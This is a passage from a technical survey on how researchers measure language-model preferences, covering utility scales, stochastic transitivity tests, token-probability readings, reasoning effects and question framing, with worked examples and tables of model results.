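Mazeika and colleagues checked whether sampling temperature affected their results by refitting the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at several settings. The average utilities correlated above 0.99 across temperatures. The number of samples mattered more, at least for GPT-4o.

A correlation that high doesn't show that a model makes the same choices at every temperature, because correlation doesn't depend on the size of the units. For one-letter answers, raising the temperature shrinks the gaps between all the fitted utilities by the same factor. The next table shows this for a model that follows a Bradley-Terry scale exactly. The last column is the strength of the preference, $|2P-1|$, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a choice that never varies.

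| Temperature | Utilities of tea, coffee and juice | Tea over coffee | Chance that two answers differ | Strength of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.88 | 21% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.73 | 39% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.62 | 47% | 0.24 |

The utilities in any two rows have a correlation of exactly 1. But at temperature 2, a user who asks about tea and coffee twice will get different answers almost half the time.

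Two sets of utilities can be highly correlated and still put many pairs of outcomes in opposite orders. If the utilities are normally distributed and correlate at 0.99, this happens for about 4.5 percent of pairs, or some 5,600 pairs among 500 outcomes. In most of these pairs the two outcomes have similar utilities, but those are also the pairs for which we need a measurement to know what the model prefers.

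The distinction matters when researchers use a fitted scale to measure coherence. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fitted a Thurstone model to choices among 500 items before and after training models on documents about invented facts and behaviors. For Qwen3-14B, the average strength of preference over all pairs fell from 65.3% to 33.4% after ordinary training on the documents, but only to 44.5% with their method, which trains an earlier version of the model and then transfers the changes. They interpret the decline as a loss of coherence. It shows that the preferences became weaker or more variable, but the table above shows a similar decline with no change in the ranking.

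### Strong stochastic transitivity

Fitting one utility scale treats every inconsistency in a language model's choices as noise around a single ranking. If the model alternates between two rankings, the fit produces a scale between the two and counts the differences as noise. To find out whether a single scale is justified, researchers need to test a prediction that the data could contradict.

The prediction follows if every option has the same kind and amount of noise, independent of the others. The probability of picking one option over another then depends only on the gap between their averages, and a larger gap never lowers it. If tea is above coffee and coffee is above juice, the gap between tea and juice is the sum of the other two gaps. The model should therefore pick tea over juice at least as reliably as it picks tea over coffee or coffee over juice. This condition is strong stochastic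 transitivity. For all options X, Y and Z,

$$\text{if } P_{XY} \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } P_{YZ} \ge \tfrac12, \text{ then } P_{XZ} \ge \max(P_{XY}, P_{YZ}).$$

A general mixture of rankings need not satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model ranks drinks as tea > coffee > juice in 70 percent of its answers, juice > tea > coffee in 20 percent, and coffee > tea > juice in 10 percent. It then picks tea over coffee with probability 0.9, coffee over juice with probability 0.8, and tea over juice with probability 0.8. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last probability to be at least 0.9.

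The Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted need not satisfy the condition either, because it lets each outcome have its own variance. If juice is much noisier than the other two drinks, the probability of picking tea can be near 1 against coffee but near one half against juice. Thurstone models with unequal variances satisfy only a weaker condition, moderate stochastic transitivity. *Is Complexity the Problem?* defines this as requiring $P_{XZ}$ to be higher than the smaller of the other two probabilities, unless all three are equal. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* describes a general family of models with this property, in which the chance of picking X over Y depends on the utility gap divided by a measure of the distance between the two options.

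Even this protection depends on the noise being normally distributed. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) uses dice to illustrate how majorities can form a cycle under other kinds of independent noise. Three dice can be numbered so that the first usually beats the second, the second usually beats the third, and the third usually beats the first, even though each die has a single average.

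Statisticians have a practical reason to assume the strong condition. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that this condition lets them estimate all the pairwise probabilities well from limited data without choosing a formula such as Thurstone's, and that the moderate and weak conditions do not. Researchers who ask about 7 percent of pairs therefore have to assume a lot about the rest.

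### Testing for several orderings

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young tested the strong condition on seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. They used four sets of 50 items and asked about all 1,225 pairs in each. Two sets had correct answers. In one, the models chose which of two US cities has more people, and in the other, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. In the third set, they chose the funnier of two jokes. The fourth came from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should hit in an unavoidable accident. Here the models chose which of two people to sacrifice. Each pair appeared in both orders and four wordings, with random letters as labels.

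The researchers wanted a test that didn't depend on the formula for the noise. They computed each item's average share of wins against the other 49. They then fitted the best rule under which a larger gap in average wins never lowers the probability that the item with the higher average is chosen, and used it to simulate 1,000 data sets with the same number of answers per pair as the real data. They compared how far the real and simulated choices fell short of the strong condition, averaged over all sets of three items. A set with no violation counted as zero.

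The real choices fell short by more than noise could explain in nearly every combination of model and data set. One violation by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, was a full cycle. The model tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Changes in wording or order could have caused these results, so the researchers repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The excess remained significant in all eight. The next table gives the median excess for the two data sets where multiple orderings improved prediction most, along with the number of orderings the researchers later estimated.

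| Model | Moral Machine: excess violation, in percentage points | Moral Machine: effective number of orderings | Half-lives: excess violation, in percentage points | Half-lives: effective number of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
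| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 2.9 | Not listed | 3.0 |

On city populations, Qwen 3.6 35B's excess was statistically significant but only 0.02 percentage points, too small to matter in practice. An excess that small could come from the method, because the simulation relies on an approximation that works best when the items' utilities are close together. An average excess of 8 or 9 points is much harder to attribute to the approximation.

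To estimate the number of orderings, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry scales. In this mixture, each answer starts with a random draw of one scale, with fixed probabilities. The language model then either picks between the two options at random or chooses according to that scale. The effective number of orderings is 1 if a single scale has all the weight and 2 if two scales share it equally. In simulations, the method recovered up to four scales well but was less reliable with five, so the figure of 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 is uncertain. The fits for Qwen 2.5 14B on the Moral Machine and Qwen 3.6 35B on half-lives also had convergence problems.

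The researchers then hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their frequencies from the rest. The mixture usually predicted them as well as or better than a single Bradley-Terry scale, with or without coin tosses. The gains were largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine, but the paper plots them without giving numbers. On jokes, the gain was small or absent, although the fits had found more than one ordering in five of the seven models.

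Chawla and colleagues conclude that language models contain several orderings instead of one noisy one, but the violations alone don't establish this. OLMo 3 7B had the largest excess on half-lives, yet the fitted mixture had only one ordering there. Gemma 4 31B also had only one ordering on both data sets in the table, and its choices still violated the condition by about 3 points. Something other than a mixture of scales must explain these cases.

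Unequal noise is one possible explanation. The researchers describe their result as evidence against any "random utility model", but they use that term only for models with one scale and identical, independent noise. Block and Marschak's broader definition also covers the mixtures that the researchers propose instead. Their test doesn't rule out Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstone model, which has separate variances, and they didn't include that model in the predictive comparison. Fitting it to the same data would show how much of the mixture's advantage remains.

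A model can also have several orderings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B had about three orderings for city populations. It placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two of them and forty-first in the most heavily weighted one. Population is a matter of fact, so these differences reflect errors rather than conflicting values. Chawla and colleagues call such persistent errors about particular items "structured confusion". A mixture fitted to moral choices could contain similar errors, for example if a model sometimes misreads a description.

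### What a good fit leaves open

The high accuracy in *Utility Engineering* is compatible with the violations found by Chawla and colleagues, as the example of the model with three rankings of drinks shows. The middle column below gives the model's true choice probabilities, and the last column gives the probabilities from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scale.

| Pair | Mixture of three rankings | Best single scale |
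|---|---|---|
| Tea over coffee | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Coffee over juice | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Tea over juice | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The scale predicts the majorities with 100 percent accuracy, although every probability is off by 10 points and the model follows a different ranking in 30 percent of its answers. Whenever one ranking has more than half the weight in a mixture, all the majorities agree with that ranking. Accuracy on majorities therefore can't show that a model has only one ranking, however many pairs the researchers hold out. Accuracy on frequencies, which Chawla and colleagues used, is a better test.

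A Thurstone model with separate variances would fit the choices among the same drinks much better. It could match all three probabilities almost exactly by giving tea and coffee similar average utilities with very little noise, and juice a lower average with a lot of noise. This model has a single scale with one very noisy option, but it implies nearly the same distribution over rankings as the mixture. Pairwise choices among three drinks give us almost no basis for preferring one description to the other.

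With more options, a mixture of orderings can look different from a single ordering with noise. In the Moral Machine data from human participants, Chawla and colleagues found one ordering with 59 percent of the weight that protected children and pregnant women, and another with 26 percent that protected doctors and executives. The two orderings differ in the positions of many people at once, which independent noise around each person would not produce. Noise correlated across items could, however, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish it from a true mixture.

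A single scale is still useful for predicting which option a model will usually choose. It is easy to estimate and covers pairs the model was never asked about. It is weaker evidence about what drives the model's behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted 28 Thurstone scales, each for one model and one kind of outcome, and all of them predicted more than 85 percent of held-out choices. The researchers then had the models compete to produce the best piece of work, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. They compared work done for outcomes high and low on each model's scale, and reported a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behavior.

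## Reading token probabilities instead of sampling

An experimenter who samples answers needs about 6,800 of them to find out reliably that a model picks tea over coffee with probability 0.51. If the model is open-weight and answers with one letter, a single forward pass (one run of the network over the prompt) gives that probability with no sampling error. Several tokens can spell the same letter, for example with and without a leading space, so experimenters add up the tokens' probabilities, as in the action likelihood.

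Song and colleagues read probabilities this way for gambles, and Wasson and colleagues for moral choices. Buchanan and Foster go further and treat the logits as utilities. Their argument starts from a mathematical equivalence.

### Softmax as a random utility model

Suppose the software added random noise to every logit and then picked the token with the highest total. With $u_i$ for the logit of token $i$ and $\tau$ for the temperature, the total is

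$$U_i = u_i + \tau\,\epsilon_i,$$

where each $\epsilon_i$ is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve in which the probability of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. This procedure picks each token with exactly its softmax probability.

The case of two tokens is the easiest to check. Token A wins if $\tau(\epsilon_B - \epsilon_A)$ is smaller than $u_A - u_B$. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws has a logistic distribution, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes, so

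$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)/\tau}},$$

which is softmax for two tokens.

Buchanan and Foster prove the general case. Hold the noise of token $i$ at some value $\epsilon$. Another token $j$ stays below it with probability $\exp(-e^{-\epsilon}e^{(u_j-u_i)/\tau})$. Multiplying these probabilities over all other tokens adds up their exponents, and the density of $\epsilon$ supplies the missing term for token $i$. Substituting $t = e^{-\epsilon}$ then leaves a simple integral:

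$$P(i) = \int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}\,dt = \frac{1}{K}, \qquad K = \sum_j e^{(u_j-u_i)/\tau}.$$

The last expression is the softmax formula with the top and bottom divided by $e^{u_i/\tau}$.

Economists call this the conditional logit model, which Daniel McFadden developed in the early 1970s. An economist who applies it to shoppers has to assume a distribution for the noise, but with a language model the experimenter knows the distribution, because the sampling software creates it. (Normal noise in place of Gumbel noise would give the Thurstone model.)

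The equivalence is weaker evidence of preferences than it may seem. Any chooser that gives every option a positive probability, even a loaded die, fits the formula, because we can treat the logarithms of its probabilities as utilities. The probabilities also determine these utilities only up to an added constant, as *RLHF and IIA* (2023) points out.

A model therefore cannot fail some consistency tests within one prompt. If a single menu lists tea, coffee and juice, the model has one logit for each, and three numbers always have an order. A cycle can appear only across prompts, for example if tea has the higher logit in a question about tea and coffee, coffee in a question about coffee and juice, and juice in a question about juice and tea. The odds between two options can also change only across prompts. They depend only on the two options' logits, and a new prompt with a third option can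 change both. For this reason, Buchanan and Foster's experiment compares answers across prompts.

### Twelve models and 170 portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested seven open-weight and five proprietary models in June 2026, none of which reasoned before answering. They built 170 portfolios from expected returns of 2 to 18 percent and standard deviations of 10 to 55 percent. Each prompt described two portfolios, or three in one test, and ended with the words "I choose Option". For the open-weight models, they placed these words at the start of the model's reply and read the logits of the option labels that could follow.

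They estimated the choice probabilities of the OpenAI and Anthropic models by sampling 20 to 50 answers per menu at temperature 1. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they read log-probabilities in the diagnostic tests and used sampled answers only to estimate its attitude to risk.

They scored each model on six diagnostics, each running from 0 to 1.

| Diagnostic | What raises the score | Does temperature affect it? |
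|---|---|---|
| Completeness | More probability on the valid labels | Yes |
| Reflexivity | More equal probabilities for two labels that describe the same portfolio | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Favoring portfolios with a higher return and lower risk | No |
| Transitivity | A third comparison that agrees with the order implied by the first two | No |
| Continuity | Passing through indifference as one portfolio gradually changes from worse than another to better | No |
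| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Odds between two portfolios that stay the same when a clearly worse third one joins the menu | Yes |

Every model scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The next table gives the other scores and an estimate of how much one percentage point of expected return raises a portfolio's logit when measured risk stays fixed.

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence | Logits per point of return |
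|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 |
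| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 |

Completeness here measures only how much probability a model puts on the answer labels, which is narrower than its meaning in economics. A model that can't compare two portfolios still scores 1 if it always answers A or B. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens, and one possible cause is formatting characters such as asterisks. The other diagnostics use only the odds between labels, so they leave out that quarter, much as other experimenters drop refusals.

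The low reflexivity scores come from models that strongly favor one label when both describe the same portfolio. Buchanan and Foster correct the other scores for this bias by presenting each menu in both orders.

Transitivity ranges from 0.857, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, to 1.000. (The paper's text gives the minimum as 0.957, which leaves out Haiku.) A model that chose at random would score 0.5, because the test covers only sets of three portfolios in which the first two comparisons imply an order, and a random third choice would match that order half the time. Haiku's score is well above chance, but its choices still formed a cycle in one of every seven sets that the test covers.

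Some of Haiku's cycles may be sampling error. If a model picks one portfolio with probability 0.6 and the experimenter takes 25 samples in each order, the other portfolio will appear to be the favorite about 8 percent of the time. Sampling error can't be the whole explanation if Haiku's preferences are strong. Also, three other models that Buchanan and Foster sampled the same way had no cycles.

They also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. With $\mu$ for the expected return and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, both in percent, it is

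$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2).$$

A positive $\beta$ means the model is risk averse. All twelve estimates were positive, ranging from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Raising the standard deviation from 20 to 30 percent lowers $V$ by about 1.5 for Qwen and 5.7 for Ministral, while one more point of expected return adds at most 1 to $V$. Two users who delegated the same investment to these two models could end up with very different portfolios.

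### Scores that depend on temperature

Reflexivity and independence both measure a gap that should be zero. For reflexivity, it is the difference between the logits of two labels for the same portfolio. For independence, it is the change in the logit difference between two portfolios when a third joins the menu. Buchanan and Foster convert the gap into a score with the formula

$$\frac{2}{1+e^{|\text{gap}|/\tau}}.$$

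The next table applies it to a model whose logit is 1 higher for A than for B, although both labels describe the same portfolio.

| Temperature | Probability of A | Reflexivity score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

The network is equally biased in every row, and only the sampling setting differs. Transitivity doesn't change with temperature because it depends only on which option is more probable. The mixture test that Song and colleagues used has the same weakness as reflexivity, since its pass rate also rose with temperature. An experimenter with access to the logits can calculate the score at any temperature from one forward pass, or report the gap itself.

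Fixing the temperature at 1 for every model doesn't make the scores comparable, because models differ in how large their logits are. In the results table, Llama 3.1 8B has the best independence score and Gemma 4 the worst. These scores imply that the third portfolio shifts the log-odds between the other two by roughly 0.16 for Llama and 2.7 for Gemma. But one point of expected return moves Llama's logit by 0.039 and Gemma's by 1.482. The third portfolio thus affects Llama's choices about as much as a 4-point change in expected return would, and Gemma's about as much as a 2-point change, so Gemma is more consistent by this measure. The calculation is approximate because it converts an average score rather than averaging the shifts themselves.

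One of Buchanan and Foster's side experiments supports this interpretation. They trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow the same utility function at scales of about 1, 2 and 4 logits per unit of utility. The independence scores were 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496. If the disturbance had stayed the same size relative to utility, the third copy's score would have fallen only to about 0.80. So the scale explains part of the decline, and the third copy also responded more to the irrelevant portfolio.

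Sampling lowers the scores of the proprietary models further. Suppose a model picks portfolio A over B with probability 0.9 whether or not a third portfolio is on the menu. If the experimenter estimates each probability from 50 samples, random differences between the two estimates will lower the independence score from 1 to about 0.75 on average. We can't tell how much higher GPT-4o's score of 0.301 would be without this noise, but a comparison between sampled models and models whose logits were recorded is biased against the sampled ones.

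### First tokens and written answers

Reading the first token's probabilities works only if the model answers with that token. A model that would write "Sure! I'd pick B" still assigns some probability to starting with A or B, and an experimenter who compares only those two probabilities may record the wrong choice.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the option label with the highest first-token probability differed from the answer in the model's text. It tested six models on 414 opinion-survey questions, with the options in ten different orders. With the least restrictive instructions, the label and the text disagreed in 66.2 percent of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3 percent for Llama 2 70B. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the mismatch ranged from 9.0 percent for Mixtral to 51.4 percent for Llama 2 7B.

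Refusals caused much but not all of the mismatch on opinion questions. Telling the models to start with a single letter generally reduced the mismatch. Showing them an example that ended in "Answer: C" often increased it, and the first-token method then recorded C about 85 percent of the time for Llama 2 70B.

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a second paper from the same group, found that written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the experimenters reworded questions or reordered options, provided the two methods often disagreed. For Mistral 7B, where they disagreed only 10.2 percent of the time, the two methods were about equally stable. Some of the first-token errors had simple causes. For example, Gemma 7B usually began with the word "Answer", so its choice came in the third token.

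These models are old, so their mismatch rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. The problem remained in later work. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, distinguish two kinds of error. A model may start with a token that isn't a label, or it may start with a label used as an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C".

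Their remedy is to start the model's reply with a phrase such as "The correct option is:" and read the next token. Across 14 benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of eight models by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B gained the most, going from 33.9 to 72.1 percent on MMLU. Clearer instructions alone raised it to 70.2 percent, so most of its original errors on that test came from the format of its replies rather than a lack of knowledge.

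Buchanan and Foster used the same remedy with their open-weight models, starting the reply with "I choose Option". Their completeness score would reveal a model that continues with something other than a label. It can't detect a label used as an ordinary word, but that error is unlikely right after "I choose Option". The drawback is that the model might not have written those words itself. As with other forced choices, a model that would have refused to choose now appears to have a preference.

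In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) found that a fixed opening had much less effect. They had ten open-weight models predict people's answers to political surveys from descriptions of those people. They used eight ways of extracting an answer and collected 32 million simulated responses. They then measured whether a model gave the same answer when the options appeared as letters or in full, and in the original or reverse order. The next table shows the agreement for models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

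| Method | Agreement across option formats |
|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.27 |
| First-token probabilities after "My answer is" | 0.32 |
| First-token probabilities with all other tokens blocked | 0.53 |
| Generated answer in a fixed format | 0.74 |
| Free text, then classified by the same model | 0.76 |

Token-probability methods also produced more invalid answers, especially for reasoning models. Ahnert and colleagues tested predictions about other people, so their results may not apply to a model's own choices. But the results show that an exact probability can be a poor guide to what the same model answers in another format. A researcher could check this by sampling full answers to a small share of the questions and reporting how often they match the first-token choice.

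### Averaging over lines of reasoning

If a model reasons before it answers, the probability that it ends up choosing option $a$ is an average over all the lines of reasoning it might write. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives the formula

$$P(a\mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(a\mid x,z),$$

where $x$ is the question, $z$ is a line of reasoning, and $\pi$ is the model's probability for a piece of text. This generally differs from the probability that the same model would give to $a$ without reasoning.

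Suppose half of a model's lines of reasoning end in portfolio A and half in B, and the model gives the letter it argued for with probability 0.99. The true probability of A is

$$0.5\times 0.99 + 0.5\times 0.01 = 0.5.$$

An experimenter who generates one line of reasoning and reads the probability of A at the end will get either 0.99 or 0.01. Either figure is exact for that line of reasoning but far off as an estimate of how often the model chooses A.

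*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) describes how the probability of an answer changes as the model reasons. At each point in the reasoning, it defines an answer distribution by averaging over all the ways the rest of the reasoning could go. In the portfolio example, the probability of A starts at 0.5, might reach 0.8 after a paragraph about growth, and ends at 0.99. The starting value describes the model's choice between the two portfolios. An experimenter has to estimate it by generating many complete lines of reasoning.

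*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) does this by averaging the answer's probability over independently sampled lines of reasoning. In the portfolio example, the average is only slightly more precise than a count of the final answers. With 100 lines of reasoning, the standard error is 0.049 for the average and 0.050 for the count. The gain is small because reading the last token's probability removes only the randomness that comes after the reasoning. Token probabilities therefore have almost no advantage over sampling for models that settle on an answer while reasoning. But if the reasoning always left the two options at even odds, a single reading would be exact.

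Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found the same effect in models that answer questions about images. One model measured a length as 3 inches when the right answer was 2, and its confidence in the wrong answer climbed as the reasoning approached it. The probability of the answer was often their best measure for separating right answers from wrong ones when models answered without reasoning, but it became much worse when they reasoned first. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained reliable. They studied correctness, but the same problem applies to preference, because by the time the model reaches its answer, the probability mostly measures whether the answer fits the preceding text.

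Experimenters can avoid the problem by switching reasoning off, as Buchanan and Foster did and as Wasson and colleagues did with GPT-5.2 and four other models. But they then measure choices that the model might not make with reasoning on. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), which Andrews cites for the effect of reasoning on consistency, found that Qwen3-4B with reasoning on was close to risk neutral and switched sharply to the gamble once its expected value exceeded the sure payment. Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion in the larger Qwen 3 models with reasoning off. The models and tasks differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

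Buchanan and Foster checked this more directly by letting four of their open-weight models explain their reasoning first. The estimate of risk aversion fell by about 45 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 43 percent for Ministral 3 8B, but rose by about a quarter for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B. The effect of return on the logits grew in all four, more than quadrupling in Llama, the largest increase. They interpret this growth as more deterministic choice, but don't say whether they averaged over several lines of reasoning for each menu. If they read the logits after only one, part of the growth would come from the logits following the reasoning the model had just written.

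### What proprietary models reveal

Companies differ in which token probabilities they provide, and their policies change. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that log-probabilities were available for GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, but not for Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or the reasoning models it tested. Ahnert and colleagues also report a 20-token limit for OpenAI. Buchanan and Foster state that OpenAI and Anthropic provide no log-probabilities, but Wasson and colleagues read them from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Buchanan and Foster may therefore have sampled GPT-4o when they could have read its probabilities.

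A list of the 20 most likely tokens is usually enough for a choice between A and B, but with more options, a label can be missing from it. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) divides the leftover probability equally among the missing labels, capping each at the probability of the least likely label on the list. Suppose A has probability 0.70, B has 0.20, and the other 18 tokens together have 0.06. The leftover is 0.04, so missing labels C and D get 0.02 each. But a missing token can't be more likely than the last token on the list. If that token has probability 0.0005, the rule overstates the probabilities of C and D by a factor of at least 40. This hardly affects which option has the highest probability, but it would distort log-odds and any score that depends on them.

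Options longer than one token can also require many forward passes. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) examines a model's preferences among 300 airports, each with a three-letter code. Getting these preferences from logits would have taken 300 to 900 forward passes, because the model may need several tokens to write a code. Labeling options with single letters avoids this, but it works for at most 26 options.

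Probabilities from a company's servers can also vary when a request is repeated. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) asked ChatGPT to grade the same piece of research several times. In one reply the probabilities were 90 percent for a grade of 3 and 10 percent for a grade of 4, and in the next they were 82 and 18 percent. The first reply began with a formatting mark that the second lacked, so the earlier tokens may have caused the shift. The probabilities sometimes differed even between identical replies. Experimenters who use such probabilities should repeat at least some of their requests.

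### Utility or a tendency to produce a token

A logit measures how strongly a model tends to produce a particular token next. Many things besides how much the model values an option can affect that tendency, so even an exact logit may not measure the option's value to the model.

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, gave models short texts in which someone draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones. A model that followed the numbers would give "red" a probability of 50.2 percent. GPT-4o gave it 99.7 percent. In other examples, GPT-4o mini often favored the first color mentioned and Llama 3.1 8B the second, whatever the numbers were. If we interpreted GPT-4o's answer as a preference, its logit gap of 5.8 would mean that it preferred one extra marble about as strongly as Gemma 4 prefers 4 extra points of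 expected return. More plausibly, GPT-4o identified the more likely color and then answered as if the question had one correct answer. It could treat a choice between two similar portfolios in the same way.

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) similarly found that a model's strong preference for one opening token was almost no guide to which openings led to good solutions. Gemma 4 31B put nearly all its probability on one opening token when solving problems, but its solutions were correct about as often when the experimenters forced it to begin with one of the next 19 most likely tokens.

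Buchanan and Foster have better evidence that logits follow the content of their portfolios. After the correction for position, their utility function, with only two attributes, explains between 89 and 98 percent of the variation in the seven open-weight models' logit gaps. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B toward two chosen levels of risk aversion, 0.0001 and 0.0045, and recovered 0.000087 and 0.00456 on new menus. Both estimates are close, but each is more than three standard errors from its target, although they report that both targets fall within the 95 percent interval. This confirms that their method can find a utility function trained into the logits, but doesn't establish that an ordinary model's logits are utilities.

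The high percentages also depend on the menus. Buchanan and Foster chose pairs of portfolios that differed a great deal, to make the estimates precise. On randomly chosen pairs, the same function explained only 48 to 71 percent of the variation. Some decline is normal when options differ less. But the estimated effect of a point of return on the logits also rose, by between 7 and 47 percent depending on the model, although the method assumes it is the same for all menus. The estimates of risk aversion, the rate at which each model trades return against risk, were fairly stable, changing by at most 12 percent.

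In the diagnostics, the models almost always ranked portfolios consistently across prompts, and a ranking depends only on the sign of each logit gap. But adding a third portfolio to the menu changed the size of the gap, even though that portfolio was worse than both of the others. An experimenter can use Gemma 4's logits to tell which of two portfolios it ranks higher and to predict how often it will answer A to that exact prompt. Claiming that it prefers one portfolio twice as strongly as another would require a logit gap that stays the same when the menu changes.

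## Changing the wording and the order of the options

A logit gap describes a model's response to one exact prompt, but many prompts can pose the same choice. Buchanan and Foster reran their portfolio experiment on seven open-weight models with two other prompts, one that gave the same numbers in a compact list and one that used neutral synonyms, such as "select" for "choose". For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate of risk aversion was 0.0091 with the original prompt, 0.0058 with the synonyms and 0.0002 with the list, which is almost risk neutral. The seven models' estimates with the original prompt ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114, so changing the prompt moved Llama's estimate by more than the difference between any two models. Gemma 4's estimate stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across all three prompts.

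The same question can be asked in different forms, each a particular combination of wording, option order and option labels. An experimenter who has answers to several forms must decide whether to treat them as repeated observations of one choice or as records of different choices.

### Four ways to treat question forms

Suppose a model picks tea over coffee with probability 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 under three question forms, and with probability 0.30 under a fourth. An experimenter who uses only one form will report a preference for tea or for coffee, depending on the form, which is fine if the model will only ever see that form in use. Averaging over the four forms gives 0.75, a preference for tea, and treats the fourth result as error. If the experimenter requires all the forms to agree, the model has no recorded preference. The experimenter can also treat the form as part of the choice situation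 and report that the model usually picks tea under three forms and coffee under the fourth.

Economists have a theory for the last of these approaches. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, extend the choice function to assign one option to each pair of a menu $A$ and a frame $f$. A frame is observable information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. They compare this with a simpler record that lists, for each menu, every option the chooser takes under at least one frame. Under certain conditions a ranking explains the simpler record, meaning that each menu's list contains exactly the options that nothing else on the menu outranks.

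Salant and Rubinstein show that the simpler record can leave out information that economists need. For example, a model that always takes the first drink on the menu will take each drink under some order, so the simpler record shows a tie among all of them. Only the fuller record shows that a shop could sell this model any drink by listing it first.

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, keep only the preferences that no frame reverses. Roughly, they count tea as unambiguously chosen over coffee if the chooser never takes coffee when tea is available. Under weak assumptions, this relation contains no cycles, and any criterion that makes finer distinctions will sometimes rank another available option above the one chosen.

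A rule that a preference must never reverse is too strict for language models, because at temperature 1 every option has some probability, and enough samples will reverse almost any preference at least once. If a model picks tea with probability 0.99 under each of six forms and the experimenter takes 100 samples per form, the chance of never seeing coffee is about 0.2 percent. The rule therefore has to apply to the most common answer to each form, or to choice frequencies above some threshold.

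The guarantee against cycles also depends on menus that many experiments leave out. Suppose a model never takes coffee when tea is available, never takes juice when coffee is available, and never takes tea when juice is available. Any choice from a menu of all three would then break one of these rules. An experiment that offers only pairs leaves out that menu, so its data can contain a cycle.

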